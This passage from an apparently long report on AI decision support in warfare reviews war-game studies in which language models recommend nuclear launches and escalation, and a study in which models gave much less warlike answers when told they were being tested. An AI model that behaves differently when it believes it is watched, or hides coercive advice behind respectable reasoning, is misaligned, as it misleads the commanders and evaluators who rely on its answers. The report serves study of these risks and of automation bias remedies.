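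In the same experiment, the English question led to a launch in 40% of runs when the prompt gave no instruction about reasoning. Adding a sentence that told the model to reason in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, more than doubled the rate. This less noticed result may be more worrying, because people drafting prompts at a headquarters would probably not expect such a sentence to matter.

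A reader could often have guessed Sonnet's recommendation from its written reasoning. In the 30 ordinary English runs of that scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. This is some evidence that the reasoning and the recommendation are connected, but not that the recommendation is good.

Time pressure seemed to have a similar effect on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In the eight games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, officers mention deadlines all the time, and few would expect this to change how a model behaves.

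The way a dispute is framed also affects how often models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over Greenland. In the neutral version, 10.7% of their actions were escalatory, a category that includes sanctions and aggressive statements as well as military threats. The share rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, but was 10.9% in a version that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

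Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset a coercive framing. Their comparison doesn't quite show that, because the 10.9% comes from models that received the legal framing without the coercive one. Results under the legal framing were about the same as under the neutral one. The percentages are also a little uncertain, since about one in eight of the English games in the archive appear to come from a mock program rather than real models.

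In these games, models sometimes gave respectable reasons for coercive moves. In one game, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score in a sample of 120 while justifying its moves in legal and institutional language. It told few detectable lies, so a check for false statements would have missed the problem.

Not every change of wording has a large effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, no model's rate of nuclear answers rose by more than about eight percentage points. The country receiving the advice mattered more, with nuclear answers averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since governments have different nuclear doctrines.

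### One commander, one answer

The models also differ greatly from one another. When the sides were level, GPT-5.2 always launched in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was against it. A model's behavior in one area may not predict its behavior in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

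These differences matter most to the software's buyers, who can test several models before they buy. They have begun to matter to users too, now that GenAI.mil offers a choice of three chatbots, because the advice a general gets may depend on which one a staff officer prefers.

Inconsistency is probably the most serious of these problems for a commander who has received only one answer. He can discount a known lean towards force, as he would with a hawkish colleague, but one answer doesn't show him what other runs would have recommended. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on a given question, a commander who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation and a 20% chance of seeing only that one. Asking five times would raise the chance of seeing it at least once to 67%.

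Asking a model the same question again takes seconds, but it only exposes unstable advice. If the commander had asked GPT-5.2 about Alpha's strike five times in English, it would have recommended launching every time, and he might have taken the agreement as a sign that the advice was sound. To detect a consistent bias, he would need to ask another model or, better, another person. An officer who wants a particular answer can also keep asking until he gets it.

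### When the prompt mentions a test

An armed force could try to measure how far a model leans toward or away from war before using it, but the model may answer differently because it is being tested. In Chupilkin's September 2026 study, 20 models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

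With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, with a drop in all 20 models. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 models with it. The change came mainly from success and public support counting for less. The weight of civilian victims rose for some models and fell for others, with no clear change overall.

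These results don't show that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence that mentioned a test also mentioned "human values", which may have worked as an instruction to consider those values, as it might for a person. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The version without the sentence hardly resembled a real decision either, since it named no countries and called for only a number.

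An armed force that tells a model in the prompt that it is being tested for safety may approve the model based on answers it won't give in actual use. Chupilkin recommends running such tests both with and without telling the model.

### Invented countries and real staffs

A defender of these tools could reply that these experiments don't resemble work in a headquarters. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". In Touchent's scenarios, launching is always the winning move and the prompt never mentions civilians. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Presenting nuclear weapons as game pieces may well make a model more likely to use them, so Payne's 95% and Touchent's 93% are poor predictions of what a model would tell military staff in a real crisis, when it might refuse to answer.

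The reply is weaker against the evidence of inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues used real nuclear-armed states, and the answers still changed from run to run. The variation comes from how the software picks tokens, which works the same whether the country is called Alpha or Pakistan. Real data might reduce the variation, because strong evidence in a report would make one answer much more likely than the rest. It could also increase the variation, because a 20-page report contains many more phrases that might change the answer. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

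Trained staff also have options that a multiple-choice test lacks. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. An officer could ask follow-up questions and would catch some bad suggestions. Military systems also have their own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that each system should be tested as configured. The models also change fast. The August benchmark tested GPT-5.2, and a month later Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6.

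### Is an expert's advice any better?

In 2024, in the closest comparison with experts, Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security specialists and language models the same war game between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. Those models are now old, and the comparison shows only where they differed from the experts, who can also be wrong about war.

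A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gave six models and groups of MBA students the same briefings and menus of actions in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each menu had three to six actions, so picking at random would have matched the students' choice about 17% to 33% of the time. The models matched it 25% to 54% of the time in the first round. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise didn't have, they matched it 16% to 33% of the time, no better than chance.

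This disagreement may be less damning than it looks, because one group of students played each role, and another group might have disagreed with it as often as the models did. But all six models chose harsher actions in the second round, while their explanations across the exercises mostly stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk, which is another reason to be wary of fluent explanations.

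Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so sharply that a comparison would need a great many of them. That is a fair reason, but without one, the largest benchmark can't show whether officers at a staff college would have given steadier or more peaceful answers than the models.

None of these studies gave officers a model's strategic advice and recorded what they did with it. The cadets Kahn and colleagues tested could check some of the advice against a guide. An officer advised by a model to threaten a neighbouring country has no such guide and may never learn whether waiting would have been better, so over-trust could be worse. Experienced officers might instead ignore the model altogether. Researchers could test this by giving groups of officers the same crisis, with model advice that favours force in some groups and restraint in others, and comparing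 their plans.

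## Which changes to screens, training and crew procedures reduce over-trust?

A good remedy for over-trust has to help people tell right advice from wrong, which is harder than making them suspicious. Ignoring the system would eliminate over-trust, but it would also discard the system's good advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system contradicts an officer's first judgement 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases. If he follows the system's advice 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, he follows wrong advice 18 times and rejects right advice 8 times. After a warning about automation bias, he follows the advice only 60% of the time. He now follows wrong advice 12 times but rejects right advice 32 times, and his correct decisions fall from 74 to 56.

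*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found a similar effect on trust. Helping participants recognise that an AI's stated confidence was too high lowered their average trust in its predictions from 5.2 to 4.4 on the study's rating scale, which was reasonable. But trust also fell when participants were helped to recognise that the stated confidence was too low, even though such an AI is right more often than its scores suggest.

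Few tests of remedies have used soldiers, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and civilian laboratories.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One proposal to counter the habit of following wrong advice is to hide the software's answer until the operator has looked at the track or photograph and recorded what it seems to be. Someone who has just written "airliner, climbing" would find it hard to overlook a conflicting "missile" label. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Doctors and pilots used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose before AI, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

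In *To Trust or to Think*, Gajos (2021) reports a civilian experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs led to less over-reliance than two simple kinds of explanation. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers tested the order of the steps directly. Trainees who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendations were less susceptible to misleading advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*).

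The effect isn't dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that also reviews this research, cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In both that study and the one Gajos reports, forcing worked less well for people who were less inclined to think hard. Crews may also be less inclined to think hard at the end of a night shift.

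Answering first did not prevent over-trust in experiments with simulated military tasks. The participants tested by Holbrook and colleagues all gave their own answer before seeing the robot's random advice, which still lowered their accuracy by roughly 20 points in both experiments. The West Point cadets also answered first, and they seem to have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, so answering first didn't eliminate algorithm aversion either. Committing to an answer may even make people less willing to change it. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much the order helped.

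*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in medicine, found that clinicians scored an average of 85% when they consulted AI before judging a case themselves and 82% when they consulted it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. These averages suggest that judging first lowers performance little, if at all, when there is time for it, but they don't show how either group coped with wrong advice.

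A variant teaches people how far to trust themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped participants match their confidence to how often they were right. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. This is one of the few remedies that could reduce both over-trust and under-trust, provided the AI's confidence also matches its accuracy. A headquarters would need a record of how often each operator's confident judgements had proved right. Exercises can supply that record, but real attacks are too rare to do so.

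If an operator spends 20 seconds independently checking each alert, 100 alerts take an extra 33 minutes. The battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so the same check would have used about a third of that time.

### Showing the uncertainty and the source data

If a screen shows only the label "tank", the operator can't tell whether the label is based on a clear photograph or is a guess. The screen could also show the photograph and, for example, that 70 of the last 100 objects with a similar score were tanks. This is meant to keep operators from treating weak evidence as strong, as the crew of the Gettysburg did when they didn't know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing.

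*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting a model's uncertainty to civilians. Calibrated frequencies, like the tank figure above, helped people adjust their confidence to how uncertain the model was, but people still followed wrong advice too often with all four. The display is probably worth having because reading a number takes only a second or two. It probably won't help much in unfamiliar conditions, where the number is likely to be wrong.

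Nobody knows which format for presenting AI recommendations works best for soldiers under stress. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the Army should run experiments to see whether confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes lead to different decisions. Hay writes that Israel's Gospel system already marks its targets with colour-coded estimates of collateral damage.

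Designers can also change how much the software recommends. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale whose steps include listing all the possible actions, narrowing them to a few, and suggesting one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research that found more automation bias when software recommended a specific action than when it only supported the analysis. A screen that showed "speed and height do not fit a missile" would therefore be safer than one that showed "hold fire", but the crew would need longer to decide what to do.

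Showing source data lets people check the advice, which helps against both over-trust and aversion, but they can check only the data they see. A reader of Schneier on Security who has worked with intelligence analysts made this point about the Israeli study, asking how an analyst could judge whether the software was leaving something out. Data can be missing without anyone intending to hide it. Even if a screen had shown staff the complete entry from the targeting database before the Minab strike, they would not have seen the analyst's 2019 note, which was in another system.

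### When explanations help and when they mislead

Much of the hope for better screens rests on explainable AI, which gives reasons for its recommendations. The most relevant military evidence is the Israeli study. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed the personnel's preference for human advice. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, the added detail was three pieces of source data for each scenario. *Black Box Warfare* concludes in its abstract that explainable features reduce aversion and promote more thoughtful evaluation.

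That is good evidence that explanations make personnel more willing to accept a machine's advice, but this is an improvement only if the advice is right. If personnel already approve too many strikes when an officer recommends them, explanations that raise approval of the software's recommendations to the same level make decisions worse. The result would be reassuring if approvals rose for sound recommendations and fell for unsound ones, but the difference in approval between human and machine advice doesn't measure that.

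Jovchevski and colleagues cite other experiments in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. An explanation can look like proof that someone has checked the suggestion. Kahn and colleagues report that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

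*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. It also cites a study in which people relied on wrong answers less when the AI gave a complete solution than when it gave a partial one, perhaps because they could follow the complete solution from start to finish.

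An explanation is useful if the user can check it without repeating the analysis. When the system outlines a gun barrel in a photograph, an analyst can see in two seconds whether the barrel is there. But checking a statement that 40 vehicles "match the enemy's pattern of preparation" would mean redoing the analysis. Most explanations of strategic advice have this problem, including the fluent ones that language models write.

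### Software that asks questions or argues back

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two failures that need different remedies. Some people never look at easily available evidence that contradicts the machine. Others look at it, see the contradiction, and defer to the machine anyway. Showing more data on the screen might help the first group but would do little for the second, because they already have the evidence.

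The three philosophers and engineers at Delft recommend "reflection machines" for both, which ask the user questions before a decision. If software warned of an invasion at the border town, a reflection machine might ask what else would bring 40 vehicles there and whether anyone had checked for an exercise, and it would leave the officer to answer.

They also recommend "defeaters", which present reasons to doubt the advice. A defeater may cast doubt on the data, for example by showing a ship's crew that IFF has failed three times that week. It may also contradict the conclusion, for example by showing that a supposed missile is flying at an airliner's speed. After the Minab strike, Palantir added what is effectively a defeater to Maven, a feature that flags inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

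The case for these tools rests mostly on argument, because Jovchevski and colleagues ran no experiment. The nearest evidence comes from civilian tests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the most frustrating to use, and crews tend to find ways around equipment that annoys them.

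Jovchevski and colleagues concede that reflection needs time and won't suit decisions that people must make within seconds. Answering one 30-second question for each of 1,000 recommendations would take more than eight hours, so an army would have to reserve the questions for the most serious decisions. The researchers also accept that users may learn to click through the questions, so they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user has written.

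One objection is that people might defer to the reflection machine itself. Its proponents reply that it asks questions and states no facts. This seems too generous, because a question like "Have you considered that this building may be a school?" conveys a fact, or a falsehood, as effectively as a statement would.

Defeaters also raise false alarms. Suppose the main software gets 10 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and the defeater objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It will object to 9 wrong recommendations and 99 right ones, so only one objection in 12 will be justified. Users might then ignore the objections, a risk that Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. Or they might take the objections seriously and reject a lot of good advice.

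### A second reviewer

Many procedures require a second person to confirm a decision. This is meant to catch mistakes that one person makes alone, and it works best if the second person has different information.

Evidence from aviation shows that having two people in the same room may not be enough to prevent over-trust, because automation can weaken the checks they make on each other. In a 1992 simulator experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly called for it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. Hay reports that crews with automated cues in NASA's flight-deck experiments also talked to each other less before deciding.

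JUSTICE (2026), a legal magazine, describes a more elaborate arrangement in the Israeli army, a "target room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets before a commander decides. People from different professions should notice different things, although they can all miss the same error if they rely on the same outdated file. The magazine describes how the process is meant to work but gives no figures on how many mistakes it catches.

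In a hypothetical example of a second check, a crew receives 100 alerts, of which 10 are real. The first reviewer accepts 90% of the real alerts and, because they trust the software too much, 30% of the false ones. The second reviewer has independent information and accepts 90% of the real alerts and 20% of the false ones. Each second check takes two minutes. The figures are averages over many such batches.

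| Procedure | Real alerts acted on | Real alerts dismissed | False alerts acted on | Time for second checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9 | 1 | 27 | None |
| Second reviewer must confirm every accepted alert | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 72 minutes |
| Second reviewer rechecks every dismissed alert | 9.9 | 0.1 | 39.6 | 128 minutes |

The mandatory confirmation in the second row cuts the false alerts the crew acts on by four-fifths. It also nearly doubles the real threats the crew dismisses, because two people now have to accept an alert before the crew acts on it. The crew avoids 21.6 false actions for every 0.9 extra misses, so the check is worthwhile if a miss is less than 24 times as harmful as acting on a false alert. That may well be true for air strikes on suspected targets. It probably isn't for an alarm that sends troops to a bunker, and there the crew would do better with the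 procedure in the last row, which guards against algorithm aversion.

These benefits depend on the second reviewer judging independently. If she copies her colleague's decision half the time, about 16 false alerts get through instead of 5. The simplest remedy is to hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded her own. It helps even more if the second reviewer uses a different sensor.

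Adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve a decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible throughout. A military should therefore measure whether its reviewers catch more mistakes than they introduce.

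### Limits on each reviewer's workload

A commander can also cap the number of recommendations each reviewer receives to prevent hasty approval, which no improvement to the screen can fix. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Israeli analysts had only seconds for each name on Lavender's list, they had no reasonable chance to check it. The resulting errors would then be due to how the army used the system rather than to automation bias.

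The cap depends on how long a proper check takes. A reviewer who works eight hours and needs ten minutes per case can handle 48 cases. At Shereshevsky's illustrative rate of 50 new targets a day, a thorough two-hour review of each would take 100 hours, or nine people working 12-hour shifts. Most armies could staff that. At a thousand targets a day, the same review would require 167 people.

The workload limit should also depend on how tired the reviewers are. A study of military undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible threats didn't improve detection when people were alert, but detection with the software held up when they were tired. So tired reviewers may still need the software but be worse at recognizing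 their own mistakes. The study didn't test a cap on workload, and the best number of cases per shift is unknown.

A cap on recommendations is easy to apply at the console but leaves some of them unread. This is usually tolerable when the system recommends targets, because an unread recommendation doesn't lead to a strike, but an unread warning may be a missed attack. A warning centre with too many alerts therefore needs more staff or a first stage that sorts the alerts, not just a cap.

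How carefully reviewers check also depends on what they are held accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and others in which people accountable for accuracy or overall performance followed fewer wrong cues, and less often failed to act when the machine gave no alert, than people accountable only for a separate tracking task. There is little other evidence on how to reduce failures to act when no alert appears. The experiment suggests that an army that judges its staff by how many targets they process will get less careful checking than one that judges them by how many they get right.

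Paperwork can encourage over-trust. If an officer must write a justification for rejecting the software's advice but not for accepting it, accepting is easier. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that difference. Hay adds that a commander who follows bad AI advice can claim to have used the best tool available, while one who wrongly overrules it looks reckless. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, recommends audit trails and people whose job is to challenge the group's assumptions.

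### Practising with a system that fails

Training can expose crews to wrong, missing and manipulated advice before they face it in real operations. This is meant to reduce the complacency that grows when a system has been right for a long time. The training takes weeks, but unlike the other remedies, it needn't slow a crew down in combat.

A medical experiment shows how fast that complacency can develop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

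Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. The academy teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and of working with it. But the two groups differed in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the cause.

Hay wants the Army to test crews with faulty AI at its combat training centres, where it can also deprive them of sleep and cut their communications. He compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. It would also give units a "responsible AI officer" to record and report errors, much as safety officers report accidents. These proposals are sensible but have little direct evidence behind them. Regular certification at least addresses the known problem that crews may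 get worse at catching mistakes after the software improves.

Instructors need to set the error rate in such exercises carefully. If half the recommendations are wrong, trainees may learn to reject a system that is wrong only once in 100 times in service. At that lower rate, though, a day's exercise may contain no mistakes to catch. Instructors could tell trainees that errors are unusually common in the exercise, and mark them down for rejecting correct advice as well as for accepting wrong advice.

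### What the Army changed after the Patriot shootdowns

The US Army tried several of these remedies after its Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Units improvised one of them, a second look before firing, during the war. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, they put their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

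The second shootdown happened under this procedure. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was in effect an order to fire. There was no missile where the interceptor was sent, and it hit the F/A-18 instead.

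The next remedy went too far. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this took Patriot "out of the fight" and that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

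In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's head of air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and much greater expertise. Over the next five years it helped the Army act on some of this advice, as Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

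The changes to equipment and procedures became best established. A new setting called Weapon Safe replaced the standby trick by requiring an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. The Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and came to accept that the system could be wrong. Instructors introduced scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the software's classification of a track.

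The Army mostly didn't carry out the deeper training reform. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school ran a demonstration course in which expert operators coached soldiers through difficult cases, and it met the team's criteria. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training. Its personnel system also moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, which Hawley estimated takes several years of full-time work.

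Hawley helped design the reforms, so he may judge the Army harshly for neglecting them. But the Pentagon's director of testing supported his main point, reporting after a Patriot trial that the system needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not practised.

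Heavy deployment has made longer training harder to arrange. In 2025, General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot the Army's "most stressed force element", according to TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*. One of the 14 available battalions had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Its crews spent many hours at the console, but routine watches seldom include the hard cases that Hawley wanted crews to practise.

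## What do laws, policies and international texts require?

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military software that only advises people, and the Pentagon's most detailed rules are for weapons. Broader policies on military AI also cover advisory software, but they are vaguer, and outsiders can rarely check whether armed forces follow them.

The laws of war apply whatever tools an army uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These precautions include verifying that a target is military, so an officer who approves a strike on a program's advice has the same duty to check as one who acts without it. But the law doesn't specify how long the check should take or how accurate the program must be. These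 rules govern attacks and set no standard for software that warns of them.

### A directive written for weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the military services and combatant commands, but not allies or the CIA. It requires weapons to allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

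The services must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and retest it after any changes. They must also obtain a legal review, certify operators' training and provide a display that shows the system's status. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt from this requirement, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

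The Pentagon's operational testing office oversees standards for the tests, though Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut its staff by about half in 2025. Congress also requires an annual report on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish its reviews, so there is little public evidence of compliance.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected such software because a person still makes the final decision. But the software shapes the options that person sees before they decide.

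That reading is mostly right. The directive applies only to weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify possible targets, alert operators to them or rank selected targets. The directive therefore covers a Patriot battery that recommends a shot, but probably not a headquarters program such as Maven that recommends a target for someone else's missile. The boundary is debatable because the Pentagon's dictionary counts "related equipment" as part of a weapon system, and a lawyer could argue that this includes targeting software. CSIS's proposal to treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system would settle the question.

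If the directive classed advisory software as semi-autonomous, the software would need testing, training and legal review, but not senior approval, which semi-autonomous weapons don't need. The training might have mattered most at Minab. The directive requires operators to understand a system's limitations, and if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. But these requirements may not be enough. The directive applies to Aegis and calls for clear information on a system's status, yet the crew of the Gettysburg didn't know that their IFF was failing.

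Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to advisory software. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, mandatory legal reviews, readable logs, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes at each of four stages would take 333 hours, or 28 people each working a 12-hour shift. If the rule set no minimum review time, a hurried unit could glance at each target and claim to have complied.

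Logs would take almost none of an operator's time, and would let investigators count how often people overruled the software and whether they were right to. (They would be less useful for finding out why a language model recommended something, because its written reasoning can omit the factor that decided the result.)

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the public version. The memorandum doesn't require the update to cover advisory software.

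Other parts of NSPM-11 do cover such software, because they apply to national-security AI in general. Agencies had 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing such AI and a curriculum on its capabilities and limitations. But they only have to publish the test methods "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national-security AI and its associated guidance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses NSPM-11's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service. Its claim that NSPM-11 removes guardrails is partly fair. NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable and calls for rigorous testing, but it leaves the details to later policies and a classified annex.

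The administration has also limited what suppliers can forbid. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the company sued after President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the forces depend. The military has good reason to want this, since a commander can't plan a campaign around software that a supplier might switch off, but it leaves the government to provide nearly all the safeguards.

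Congress could put some requirements into law. In July, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that one committee had approved such rules, and in October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called for guardrails in the annual defence act. On 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass that act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The previous year's act provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing of targeting software in the meantime.

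### General principles and the evidence of compliance

The Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to decision-support systems. In 2021, the Pentagon added six tenets for carrying them out. Together, the principles and tenets call for methods that staff can audit, testing throughout a system's life, real-time monitoring and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each service or agency is responsible for following them, with guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

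GAO's review offers some of the best public evidence of compliance. GAO surveyed officials from 10 projects, including tools for recognising targets and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. But four said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. Without such monitoring, a detector that worked in the desert could start failing in a green landscape without anyone noticing.

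The survey can't show how common these gaps are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the sample covers fewer than 3% of them. Some of the sampled projects were also at an early stage.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help, is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reported that the division had filled three of its 10 posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April. A council for resolving shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

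### The case against rules that slow adoption

Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

This argument is strong for early warning. If a new detector could have found the drone that hit Port Shuaiba, every month spent approving the detector would have left soldiers exposed. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot in 2003 showed that a safety rule can remove a defence. Understaffing makes delay more likely. If Congress required the three people in the Responsible AI Division to approve all 378 projects, each person would have 126 to examine.

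But the argument applies mainly to approvals, and it is much weaker against testing and record-keeping. An army gains little from fielding a detector sooner if it raises so many false alarms that crews ignore it, and the army has to measure those alarms to find out. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI. The Pentagon once made a similar case. GAO notes that the department intended its responsible-AI policy to speed adoption by giving people grounds for trust.

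The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that speed has military value but wants Congress to act before programmes become too entrenched to change. It proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. Israeli officers reportedly spent four times as long on a name from Lavender, so five seconds would hardly guarantee a real check.

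ARI's other proposal would do more for advisory software. The supplier would have to document the system's tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awarded a contract. Before sending a program to the Philippines, for example, a buyer could see that it had been trained only on desert images.

### Automation bias in international texts

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The United States launched the declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The State Department's introduction counts decision-support systems as military AI, so the training provision covers systems that give advice as well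 as weapons. The declaration relies on training to prevent over-trust, but there is little direct evidence that military training does so.

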